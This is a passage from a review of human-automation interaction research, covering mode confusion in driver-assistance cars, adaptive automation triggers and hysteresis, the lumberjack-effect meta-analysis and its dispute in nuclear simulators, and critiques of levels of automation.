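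Six months on real roads is far longer than a typical simulator session, and it gives a driver time to get used to the system and perhaps become careless. Even an expert on mode confusion experienced it herself. But her expertise may have led her to notice and record problems that another driver would have ignored, and she was testing the car against rules she had helped to write. A study of one driver in one car can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is among drivers.

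Her assessments of her own awareness are the weakest part of the evidence, given how poorly such ratings match objective measures.

### Mode confusion in newer cars

In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to improve the safeguards on Autopilot. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Tesla acknowledged in its filing that the prominence and scope of the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis, but it promised to make the warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion.

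The remedy included more prominent visual alerts, NBC Los Angeles reported, and an option to start the automatic steering with a single pull, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*. Drivers who choose this option no longer have to remember which number of pulls starts which function. But it adds another setting, so someone who borrows the car has to find out what one pull does.

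The recall is weak evidence that mode confusion caused crashes, because NHTSA's investigation focused on how poorly Autopilot kept drivers engaged. In 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall remedy was adequate.

An experiment by Fjollë Novakazi suggests that better displays may not be enough to prevent mode confusion. Sixteen people used a car on a public highway that appeared to drive itself but relied on hidden human control. In one mode, they had to supervise it constantly. In the other, they could stop watching the road but had to take over if the car asked them to. Novakazi tested two interfaces, and people became confused about the modes with both. They also failed to take necessary actions and took wrong ones. The main reason appeared to be their existing ideas about driving automation.

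This is a problem for the salience principle. A display can make the active mode clear, but that does little to help a driver who wrongly believes the mode lets them stop watching the road. The experiment had only two interfaces and 16 people, so it can't rule out that a better display would have corrected some of those beliefs.

A survey cited by the NTSB also found that between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partially automated cars as fully self-driving. These cars differ in what they can do and how manufacturers advertise them, so it is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the displays.

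In its 2026 report on the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB blamed overreliance, distraction in both crashes, and alcohol impairment in the Philadelphia crash, but not mode confusion. It also concluded that both drivers were familiar with what the system could do. A clearer mode display would therefore probably have done little to help the San Antonio driver, who could have known which mode the car was in and still looked at the touchscreen.

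### Whether modes are the price of capability

One objection to limiting modes is that a system with fewer modes can do less. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways, a restriction the NTSB considers beneficial. If BlueCruise had only one mode, Ford would have to either give up hands-free driving or allow it on unsuitable roads. AI agents have permission modes for a similar reason, since users want to supervise some tasks more closely than others.

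A new function does not always need a new state for the user to track. Andre and Degani argue that adding functions can make a product less useful if people can't tell which mode they are in. The remote control in their example could send the "mute" command to the television in every mode. It would still operate four devices, and someone muting the television to answer the phone would not need to remember which mode the remote was in.

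BlueCruise already does something similar with steering. A driver can make small corrections within the lane without switching the system off. In a car without this feature, the same correction may end the automatic steering, and the driver then has to notice that it has stopped and restart it. The NTSB cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that shared steering makes a car follow the centre of its lane less precisely but keeps the driver more engaged. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

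A designer can also automate the changes between states. An automatic gearbox may have eight forward gears, but the driver usually has to know only that the car is in "drive", because the exact gear rarely affects what the driver should do. On a long, steep descent, however, the driver may have to select a low gear to avoid overheating the brakes. A designer can safely hide a state only if knowing about it would not change what the user does. Ford's 65 mph threshold fails this test, because a driver who knew about it would have a good reason to watch more carefully for stopped vehicles at 70 mph.

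Researchers disagree about which states a driver needs to see. Tinga and colleagues base their modes on what the driver is responsible for. They put cars that control only speed in the same mode as cars that also steer, because the driver has to stay involved in both. Carsten and Martens want the display to show which parts of the driving the car is handling, such as keeping to its lane or changing lanes. Tinga and colleagues' approach gives the driver fewer modes to learn, but a Tesla driver could not tell from a label for that shared mode whether the car was steering.

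## Automation that changes its level during use

A level of automation that suits an air traffic controller in the busiest hour of the day may leave the same controller with almost nothing to do at three in the morning. Experiments in the 1990s hinted that automation improves awareness when people are overloaded and reduces it when they have time to spare. If so, no fixed level can suit both hours. Adaptive automation therefore changes its level during use, taking over some of the work when the person has too much to do and handing it back before their attention drifts. Because too little work can do as much harm as too much, the aim is to keep the person within what *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* calls "a band of 'proper' workload".

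In adaptive automation the system changes the level of automation, whereas in adaptable automation the person changes it. An aircraft autopilot is adaptable, as Taylor and colleagues note in *What to Automate* (2013), because the pilot can adjust its level at any time. Many researchers use "adaptive" for both, including O'Hara and Higgins in *Adaptive Automation* (2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their favourable conclusions therefore also cover systems whose level only the operator can change.

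### What can trigger a switch

An adaptive system needs a trigger, some sign that the person now needs more help or less. The simplest trigger is a critical event chosen in advance by the designer, such as an engine fire or a twentieth aircraft entering the sector. Operators can learn such a rule and predict when the automation will start. But the rule takes no account of the person, as Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. It gives a veteran who is coping easily the same help as a struggling beginner.

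Automation can also change its level based on the operator's measured performance, which tailors the change more closely to the individual. In a 2009 experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, students supervised several unmanned vehicles and pressed a key when a target moved on the map. If they missed too many movements, the system began to recognise targets for them. These students noticed more movements and reported a lower workload than students who had automated target recognition throughout, but their situation awareness was about the same.

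A system that responds to falling performance can't help until performance has already dropped. People also work harder to protect their main task, so their scores may hold up until they are close to their limit. For this reason, researchers often add a minor task, such as watching a gauge, that people do only when they have attention to spare. When they start to neglect the gauge, they probably have no attention to spare. In a quiet control room, an operator may act so rarely that there is hardly any performance to measure.

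Physiological signals are available even when the person does nothing visible. They include heart rate, eye movements and the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They might reveal overload before the person makes a mistake. But they change quickly and differ from person to person, and talking, moving or becoming upset can alter them. O'Hara and Higgins were unsure whether these signals would work in a real control room.

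A model of the operator can predict a busy period from the system's state, expected events and what operators usually do next. The system could then take over work before that period starts. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, notes that switches planned this way are easier to predict but less useful when events are unpredictable, as in an emergency.

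Designers can also combine triggers, so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. For example, a heart-rate reading might trigger a change in the level of automation only if performance was also falling. O'Hara and Higgins thought combinations were promising, but found too little research to say which triggers to combine.

### Thresholds and hysteresis

Whatever the trigger, the system needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose it estimates a controller's workload every two seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and the machine can take over routine messages, which lowers the workload by 15 points. A rule with one threshold could work like this:

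1. Estimate the workload.
2. If it is above 70, give the messages to the machine.
3. If it is 70 or below, give them to the controller.
4. Wait two seconds and start again.

If the traffic pushes the workload up to 75, the machine takes over the messages and the workload falls to 60. Since 60 is below the threshold, the machine hands the messages back, and the workload returns to 75. The messages switch between the operator and the machine every two seconds, although the traffic has not changed.

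The usual way to prevent repeated switching is hysteresis, a lower threshold for switching off than for switching on. Suppose the machine takes over the messages when the controller's workload rises above 70 and returns them only when it falls below 50. At 75 the machine takes them, and the workload drops to 60, which is still too high for it to return them. When traffic eases and the workload falls below 50, the machine returns the messages. The workload then rises to less than 65, which is too low to trigger another switch.

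In general, the gap between the thresholds must be at least r + 2e, where r is the relief from the automation and e is the largest error in the estimate. With 15 points of relief, a gap of 20 points allows errors of up to 2.5 points in either direction.

Hysteresis leaves automation on after the operator has stopped needing it. A controller whose unaided workload has fallen to 67 could manage the messages by hand, but the system still handles them. The wider the gap between the thresholds for turning automation on and off, the longer people spend with more automation than they need, which adaptive automation should prevent.

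A system can also delay switching until a change in performance lasts. Montgomery had 18 students control the water levels in two reservoirs while they monitored a set of gauges, which a computer could take over. Under one rule, the computer took over the gauges, or signalled the student to switch, as soon as performance crossed a threshold. Under the other, it did so only if performance kept declining for two more display updates. Students averaged 1,577 points under the delayed rule and 1,377 under the immediate one. O'Hara and Higgins found almost no guidance for designers on where to set the thresholds or how long each setting should last.

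### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known evidence for returning automated tasks to the operator comes from Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic system managed the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed.

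In one adaptive group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In the other, only people who had monitored poorly did. A control group never got the task back. All the groups missed most of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes of using it. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. According to O'Hara and Higgins, monitoring improved by about 66%.

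This supports the idea that people monitor a task better if they have recently done it. Bainbridge had similarly recommended, in 1983, a short period of manual control in every shift. The result is weaker support for sophisticated triggers, because the group that followed a fixed timetable improved too. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it cannot show how often an operator would need one. O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures.

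### Which level and which part of the task

Kaber and Endsley studied the level and timing of automation together in their 2004 paper, using the boxes and gauge tasks from Kaber's dissertation. The machine helped at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60% of the time. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels gave them better awareness, but this did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. They had more attention left for the gauge when the automated periods were longer.

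Performance was generally best with low-level automation and with the longest automated periods, but not when the two were combined. A designer therefore cannot choose the level and timing of automation separately. Control switched on a fixed schedule regardless of how busy the operators were, so the experiment tested the effects of alternating control, not what should trigger a switch.

*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) examines which stage of the work to adapt when changes in automation are triggered by the operator's performance. The study recruited 47 students, seven of them for a pilot. The students cleared simulated aircraft to land and watched a gauge when they had time. If they monitored the gauge poorly, the machine took over one stage of the landing task, and it gave that stage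 back when they improved.

Students coped better when the machine took over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it took over interpreting information or making decisions. One likely reason is that a person can resume a simple action at once, but has to work out the reasoning behind a half-finished decision before continuing it. Kaber and colleagues also likened automation that switches on and off to unreliable automation, especially if nobody tells the operator about the change. They cite a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury, in which people using unreliable automation did better when it gave them information than when it recommended decisions.

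These results agree with Endsley's advice to automate information and routine work before decisions. But Hilburn and colleagues (1997), whose work Kaber and colleagues review, found a more favourable result for decision aids. Experienced air traffic controllers used a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft and suggested solutions. Their workload rose less when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or always off. Controllers who already know how to solve a conflict may find it easier than students do to start and stop using such advice.

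The kind of help matters as well as its timing. Taylor and colleagues had students drive an unmanned ground vehicle, look for threats and spot changes on a map. Help that arrived when demand was high worked better than constant help if it addressed what was making the task hard. Mismatched help was much less useful and sometimes added to the workload. A trigger that detects only that a person is overloaded, and not why, could easily bring in the wrong help.

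### Brain signals against a button

In two experiments published in 2006, Bailey and colleagues compared switching automation on and off based on EEG with switching it by hand. Students tracked a moving target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and watched for failures in an automatic system. Only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control.

In the first experiment, a computer calculated an engagement index from the strength of the student's brain waves in three frequency bands:

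engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta waves are the fastest of the three, and a higher index should mean the person is more engaged. The computer averaged the index over 20 seconds, updated it every two seconds and compared it with the student's average during practice. To counter any drift from that average, the computer automated the tracking when engagement was high and returned it to the student when engagement was low.

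In the second experiment, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted the machine to track for ten seconds. Each experiment also had a control group, whose members got the same schedule of switches as a partner but could not influence it. After exclusions, 36 students remained in each experiment.

| What controlled the switching | Reported workload | Error in fuel task | Failures detected |
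|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own EEG | 58.6 | 159.8 | 87% |
| A partner's EEG | 63.3 | 146.3 | 77% |
| The student's own button | 73.5 | 182.8 | 89% |
| A partner's button | 60.5 | 127.7 | 82% |

The students with the button reported a higher workload than their partners and managed the fuel worse. Their workload was also higher than in the group with EEG switching, but the two groups did not differ significantly in performance. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to automate is itself a task that takes attention from the other tasks.

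That seems right, but the button was poorly designed. Each press gave only ten seconds of help, so a student who wanted three minutes would have had to press it 18 times. Most students had the automation on only about 7% of the time. A switch that stayed on until they turned it off would have taken much less effort. In a 2012 experiment by Kidwell and colleagues, which O'Hara and Higgins describe, people who changed the level of automation themselves performed better and felt more confident than people whose level the system changed according to their performance. They too reported a higher workload.

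The EEG results are less impressive than the workload comparison suggests. Students generally did no better when their own brain signals controlled the automation's switching than when a partner's did, though they should have if their own signals had picked good moments to switch. The exception was situation awareness among students whom a questionnaire had identified as prone to complacency. They remembered fewer instrument readings than the other students when the switching followed a partner's signals, but about as many when it followed their own. Remembering readings is level 1 awareness, and the experiment did not test whether students understood them.

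An earlier experiment by Sebok and colleagues (2003) did find an advantage. According to O'Hara and Higgins, students whose own EEG triggered the help tracked better and reported a lower workload than students who got it on a partner's schedule or at random. So it is still unclear how much the timing matters.

### Switches that nobody asked for

Adaptive automation supports Endsley's principle of involvement because it regularly gives operators tasks that a fixed system would do itself. But each automatic switch is also a mode change that the operator did not command, like those that surprised Boeing 737 pilots.

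Montgomery measured this problem in an experiment with 17 students, using the same reservoirs and gauges. Students made a mode error when they responded to a gauge that the computer was controlling. They made these errors on 1.4% of the display updates under automation when they did all the switching, 6.1% when the computer took the gauges and the student took them back, and 9.4% when the computer switched in both directions.

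A tone and a label above the gauges had announced each switch the computer made. These clear signals evidently did not make up for students having no part in the change, although a better signal might have helped more. Students did catch more of the critical gauge readings under the best automatic method (95%) than when they controlled the switching (86%). When they had control, though, they had a reason to use automation sparingly, because they earned points for the gauges only while handling them by hand.

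Switching between levels of automation can also disrupt the work. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011), in a study that O'Hara and Higgins summarise, found that switching harmed performance when the task load was high. This is a serious problem for adaptive automation, because the system is supposed to step in when the load is high.

### Who should decide

Endsley argues that operators should normally switch the automation on and off themselves, except in emergencies that leave them no time to respond. *Autonomous Horizons* proposes "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task can pass back and forth between person and machine as circumstances change. The error rates Montgomery reported support letting operators control the switching, and O'Hara and Higgins found that operators generally prefer this.

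Letting operators change the level of automation themselves assumes that they know when they need help. An overloaded operator may not have time to ask for it, and O'Hara and Higgins note that operators sometimes don't use such controls because using them adds work. A complacent operator sees no reason to take back any tasks. People also judge their own awareness so inaccurately that they are unlikely to notice in time that it is slipping.

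Operators seem to find it harder to take work back than to hand it over. In Montgomery's first experiment, students who had to reclaim the gauges themselves left them with the computer for 53 display updates on average, compared with 30 when the computer returned them. This is a reason to let the system hand work back, but failing to notice a returned task is more dangerous than failing to notice that the machine has taken one. The returned task is left undone, whereas the operator may merely duplicate the task the machine has taken.

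People also object more to some interventions than to others. Itoh and Inagaki (2014) tested a car that could respond when a driver began to steer towards a passing vehicle. O'Hara and Higgins report that taking over the steering worked better than a warning or a stiffer steering wheel, but drivers rated it lower. Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan had suggested that people will accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but may resist one that stops them doing what they want. If designers ignore this, drivers may switch off the safety feature.

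### Proposals, overrides and plays

The person and the system can share the decision to change the level of automation. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes arrangements in which each can suggest a change for the other to approve. Montgomery tried a simple version in the second experiment. When performance crossed the limit, a tone signaled the student to switch, but only the student could make the change. If the student ignored the advice, the label above the gauges turned from white to blue, then green, yellow and red.

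Students made fewer mode errors when the computer proposed taking over the gauges than when it took them over by itself. The proposals became more insistent over time, similar to the gradual feedback that Woods and Sarter wanted in cockpits. But a proposal still interrupts people who are already struggling, and it can't help a pilot who has lost consciousness.

Another compromise lets the system change the level of automation first and the person overrule it. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* tested this with a simulated robot arm. O'Hara and Higgins report that students performed better and had a lower workload under this scheme than under fixed automation or purely automatic or manual switching. The students also liked it best, but they preferred making the change themselves to having the system do it, because they had more control and the automatic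 changes sometimes confused them. To use an override, people must notice the switch and have time to respond.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed delegation by playbook, named after the set moves that a sports team practises. The operator calls a "play", such as searching a valley with two drones, and the machine works out the details. Operators who want more control can specify the route or the order of the steps, and those who are busy can leave these to the machine. The level of automation changes with every instruction, but operators have a good chance of remembering instructions they gave themselves.

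Shaw and colleagues (2010) tested something close to this, as O'Hara and Higgins describe. Students controlled three unmanned aircraft either by hand only, with the option of automatic scripts for jobs such as targeting, or with the further option of full autonomy, in which they only approved the use of weapons. They tracked more targets when they had more options. When something happened that the automation could not handle, students with automation took over the affected part by hand and automated more of the rest. They dealt with these events no faster than students without automation, but apparently no slower.

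The experiment had no group with a fixed level of automation, so the extra options may have helped only because they included more automation. Operators can also lose track of how much of a long play the machine has completed, as they can with any queue of tasks.

### What the nuclear regulator's review found

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation, as they broadly define it, generally improves performance, while its effects on awareness and workload vary between studies. But several experiments compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so any automation might have produced the same gain. Most participants were students with little training, who worked on simulations far simpler than a real control room.

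They found few such systems in use anywhere. Those in the nuclear industry all relied on the operator's command, which makes them adaptable rather than adaptive. Électricité de France built a prototype in which operators could choose how much of a procedure to automate, but nobody had published a test of it. NuScale, an American company, was designing plants in which as few as six licensed operators would run up to 12 reactors from one control room. The automation would carry out a start-up in stages, and the operators would check each stage before starting the next. NuScale also planned for operators to do some normally automated tasks by hand occasionally, to keep up their skills.

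General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a system for normal operations that operators can set to manual, advisory or automatic. The system changes its setting by itself only if the reactor shuts down suddenly or the turbine trips, when it returns to manual. The operators therefore get this work back just as they become busy, which is the reverse of what adaptive automation is meant to do. This is probably justified, since a system designed for normal operations may not be fit to control an abnormal plant. Automation triggered by high workload can take over only the tasks it can still do, and in an emergency there may be few.

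## The dispute over levels of automation, 2010 to the present

When a reactor's automation returns to manual in an emergency, the operators have to work with whatever understanding they have kept. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues argue that the more the automation had been doing, the worse the operators will perform. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, writes that automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails.

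Consider two computer systems that help surgeons navigate inside a patient's body, one more automated than the other. If the hypothesis is right, surgeons using the more automated system will be faster and more accurate and find the job easier while both systems work, but will do worse than the other surgeons if both systems fail. The hypothesis is therefore stronger than the obvious point that people do worse when a useful tool breaks.

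### The meta-analysis of 2014

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the hypothesis in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, including Endsley's from 1995 and 1999. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks ranged from air traffic control to fault-finding in a plant, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at rank 0. None of the experiments compared a higher level of automation with a later stage, a comparison that would have made the ranking unclear.

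The team also ranked the results. Two conditions got different ranks for performance only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise they tied. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, the formula is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Three conditions form three pairs. If performance rises with automation in two of them and falls in the third, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. A tau of 1 means that performance rises at every step, and −1 means that it falls at every step. Averaged over the experiments, the results were:

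| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, and Onnasch and colleagues thought these results confirmed the lumberjack effect fairly conclusively. That seems too strong for the drawbacks of automation. The benefit in routine work is clear, but the p-values for failures and awareness come from one-sided tests, and the usual two-sided tests would roughly double them to 0.06 and 0.10. Only five of the 11 experiments on awareness found a loss, while four found no effect and two found an improvement.

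The awareness measure also combined SAGAT scores and questionnaires with errors such as following wrong advice. Such an error may well reflect poor awareness, but it is also poor performance during an automation failure, so the results for awareness and for failures are less independent than they look.

Ranking by significance counts a takeover that is one second slower the same as one that is a minute slower, and it counts a small experiment that misses a real effect as having found none. Onnasch and colleagues chose this method because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. They acknowledged that it might have led them to underestimate some trends.

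### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or interprets information with automation that also helps choose an action. In these, the trade-off was much sharper, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that serious losses in performance after a breakdown begin when the machine takes over some of the choosing. Their explanation is that people remember what they have worked out themselves better than what they are told, so a person who has been choosing actions knows more about the situation when the machine stops.

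This is the meta-analysis's most useful finding for designers, and it fits Endsley's advice to automate information before decisions. But only two of the six experiments measured how people performed by hand after a breakdown, and both came from the same team, which included Onnasch and Manzey. The boundary may be real, but this is too little evidence to show that it holds for other tasks.

The meta-analysis also counts against the advice to choose a medium degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without costs. They recommended that designers concerned about how well operators take over when automation fails keep those operators at least partly involved in both choosing actions and carrying them out.

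### When the trade pays

Whether a higher degree of automation is worth the risk depends on how often it fails. Suppose that automation gains G over manual work each time it works, loses L each time it fails, and fails in a share p of cases. The average gain per case is (1 − p)G − pL, so automation pays as long as

p < G ÷ (G + L)

A haulage company might have to choose between two route planners. The first shows forecasts and road closures on one map and leaves the choice of route to the dispatcher. It saves $2 per route when it works and costs $100 when it fails. The second chooses a route and sends it to the driver. It saves $3 when it works but costs $1,100 when it fails, because nobody notices the problem until the lorry is stuck in the snow. The first planner saves money overall if it fails on fewer than 2 in 102 routes, or about 2%. The second saves money overall only if it fails on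 fewer than 3 in 1,103, or about 0.27%.

The company also has to compare the planners with each other. If they fail equally often, the picker gains $1 more than the map when it works and loses $1,000 more when it fails. By the same formula, the limit is a failure rate of 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. At failure rates between 0.1% and 0.27%, the picker is better than manual work but worse than the map, so a trial that compared it only with manual work would mislead the company.

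| Failure rate | Average gain per route, map | Average gain per route, picker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.99 | $2.89 |
| 1 in 500 | $1.80 | $0.79 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.98 | −$8.03 |

A rare but very costly failure can reverse the answer. Suppose the picker also causes one extra fatal crash per ten million routes, and the company puts the cost of a crash at $10 million. That adds $1 to the average cost of a route. Even if ordinary failures happen only once in 10,000 routes, the picker's gain falls to $1.89, slightly less than the map's.

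The company would probably never learn this from its own records. If 200 lorries each drive one route a day, they cover 73,000 routes a year, and the company can expect one such crash in about 137 years. Until then, the picker would look much better in its accounts. For failures this rare, a designer has to rely on simulations, pooled records from many companies, or an argument about how the operator would cope.

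The formula treats the rate and severity of failures as independent. If operators watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails, making it more reliable will also make each remaining failure more severe.

### The automation conundrum and the oversight model

The lumberjack effect concerns how much the machine does, while Endsley's automation conundrum also covers how reliably the machine does it. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley explains that "more automation" can mean that the machine handles more functions, works for longer periods, operates at a higher level or carries out longer sequences of tasks. Each of these makes the operator less likely to take over successfully.

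Despite the conundrum, more reliable automation can still be safer overall. Suppose that an improved system fails once in 100,000 cases instead of once in 1,000, while the share of failures that the operator does not catch rises from 10% to 50%. Uncaught failures then fall from 1 in 10,000 cases to 1 in 200,000, which makes the system 20 times safer. But if the manufacturer still assumes that operators miss only 10% of failures, it will expect one uncaught failure in a million cases, when the true rate is five times as high.

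Endsley's human-autonomy system oversight model, published in 2017 in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes two causes of lost awareness. First, operators come to trust automation that works well, so they pay more attention to other tasks, especially when busy. Second, they become less engaged and process information passively, which Endsley and Kiris had already blamed in 1995. The loss of awareness makes operators slower and less effective when they have to take over.

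In her 2018 slides, Endsley lists reliability as one source of trust, along with how recently the system failed, how understandable and predictable it is, and how confident people are that they could do the task themselves. She distinguishes general trust from trust in the present situation, which depends on whether the system is getting good data and working within the conditions its programmers planned for. Operators have to look at the system to check this, but they look less often when they trust it, so trust can keep rising until something goes wrong.

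In the model, designers can intervene in several ways. A better interface can help operators see at a glance what the automation is doing. Engagement and workload are also affected by the level of automation, changes to that level during use, and the granularity of control, or how detailed the operator's commands are. For example, a drone operator might steer by hand, program a route, call a preset play or state a goal.

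As a summary of earlier research, the model is useful for finding where a design might go wrong. But it predicts only the direction of each effect, not its size, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether a better display would make up for a higher level of automation. The model's last link is also uncertain, since students in the boxes experiment understood the situation well under Automated Decision Making and still recovered badly.

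### Four studies in nuclear simulators

Most of the experiments behind the lumberjack effect used students on simplified tasks. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results applied to professionals. In their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies from nuclear power plant simulators.

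In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when something failed. A process expert pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to be out of the loop. The researchers combined these records with awareness scores, performance, video and interviews to identify 17 probable cases, which experts then examined individually. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur. But the operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, so they had good reason to watch it closely. The study therefore provides little evidence about operators who have used such a system for years.

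The second study, from 1998, raised doubts about the idea of a level of automation. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check these classifications by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often people took over from them manually. They could arrive at almost any classification, depending on how they combined the figures. This is a serious problem for anyone assigning a single level to a whole plant, but less of one for a designer deciding whether one system should carry out a step or only recommend it.

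The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written operating procedure a computer automated. In the first, run on an Électricité de France simulator, automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance when something failed. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the computer.

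The remaining study, Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), is the most important because it used licensed crews on realistic tasks. They reported that awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled a failure. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

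### Whether the nuclear study was a proper test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections to this last study. They pointed out that the automation never failed. The computer helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system, and the fault was a valve in that system that did not close. A computer that keeps helping while the crew deals with a valve might well improve their performance, and more help might improve it further.

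They also objected to the awareness measure, which asked operators which readings were important. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so a good answer could reflect general knowledge of the plant rather than awareness of its present state.

The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation improved routine work at the expense of handling failures. It also had only eight crews. If a researcher counted which of two conditions each crew did worse in, the result would be statistically significant only if all eight did worse in the same one. A test that uses the size of the differences can detect more, but it could still miss a modest effect.

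The operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. As the degree of automation rose, they reported more difficulty working with it and more out-of-the-loop problems. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance had not changed. That is partly fair, since people judge their own awareness poorly. But experienced operators may know that they had less spare capacity, even if they still performed well enough.

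The objection about the valve is the least convincing of the five. In the 1985 China Airlines accident, an engine failed and the captain lost control even though the autopilot kept working. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation safety events to argue that automation failure had been defined too narrowly. Randall Mumaw responded in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human factors specialists should mainly ask what the interface conveys to the crew, both when automation fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident.

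In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their conclusion that the lumberjack effect lacks evidence in complex work. They are right about the lack of evidence, but their own study does not show that the effect is absent, because it has too few crews and its awareness result depends on a questionable measure.

The procedure task may also have been an easy case. Crews follow a procedure step by step, which gives them regular chances to check the plant. Endsley expects more trouble where a machine controls something continuously, as a car's steering system does, or works through a long queue of tasks. An experiment that found a trade-off with such automation would not contradict the nuclear result.

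### The case against levels

Kaber, who devised the ten-level taxonomy with Endsley and had worked on levels for decades, published a critical review of models based on levels of automation in 2018. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report that Kaber found the results of individual experiments inconsistent and thought that models based on how people process information might not describe operators of complex systems. He still wanted to keep levels, because they were convenient and designers had nothing better, and he hoped that more detailed models would make better predictions.

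Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber's diagnosis but not his remedy. They argued that more detailed models need even more data, and quoted Price's 1985 judgement that "such data do not now exist, and they probably never will". They also thought it wrong to keep a poor model for lack of an alternative. In their view, the problem is the concept of levels itself, so further refinement would not help.

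Their evidence included a table of five experiments with participants other than students, four of them from the 2014 meta-analysis. For routine performance, tau was −0.82 in one experiment, 0 in three and 1 in another. An experiment with air traffic controllers found no consistent effect on any measure. The one with airline pilots found a clear benefit for routine performance but gave no result for takeovers. The table shows that the effect is unproven among professionals, but it is much weaker as evidence against the effect, because some of the experiments were small and few measured what happens after a failure.

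Jamieson and Skraaning also described practitioners who had tried levels of automation and given them up. According to a 2013 report for the FAA, several airlines began with policies that defined the levels as a strict hierarchy. But pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently, in many combinations that do not fit a single ranking. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

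A similar case comes from oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield services company Schlumberger said that a technical group on drilling automation had reviewed the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did. This evidence comes from only one room of engineers, but the scales were meant to help people like them.

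Car makers still use levels. Kaber cited the engineering society SAE's scale for driving automation as evidence of their value. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both can act on the car's speed or steering. Sheridan himself later wrote that levels were never "a prescription for designing automation", as Canellas and Haga (2020) note. He gave the US road safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

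Levels also leave many design questions open. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

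Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed an alternative in 2018. They want designers to start from interdependence, the ways a person and a machine rely on each other. A designer breaks the task into parts, then asks what the person and the machine can each do in every part and how one could help the other. The answers determine what the person and the machine must each be able to observe, predict and direct.

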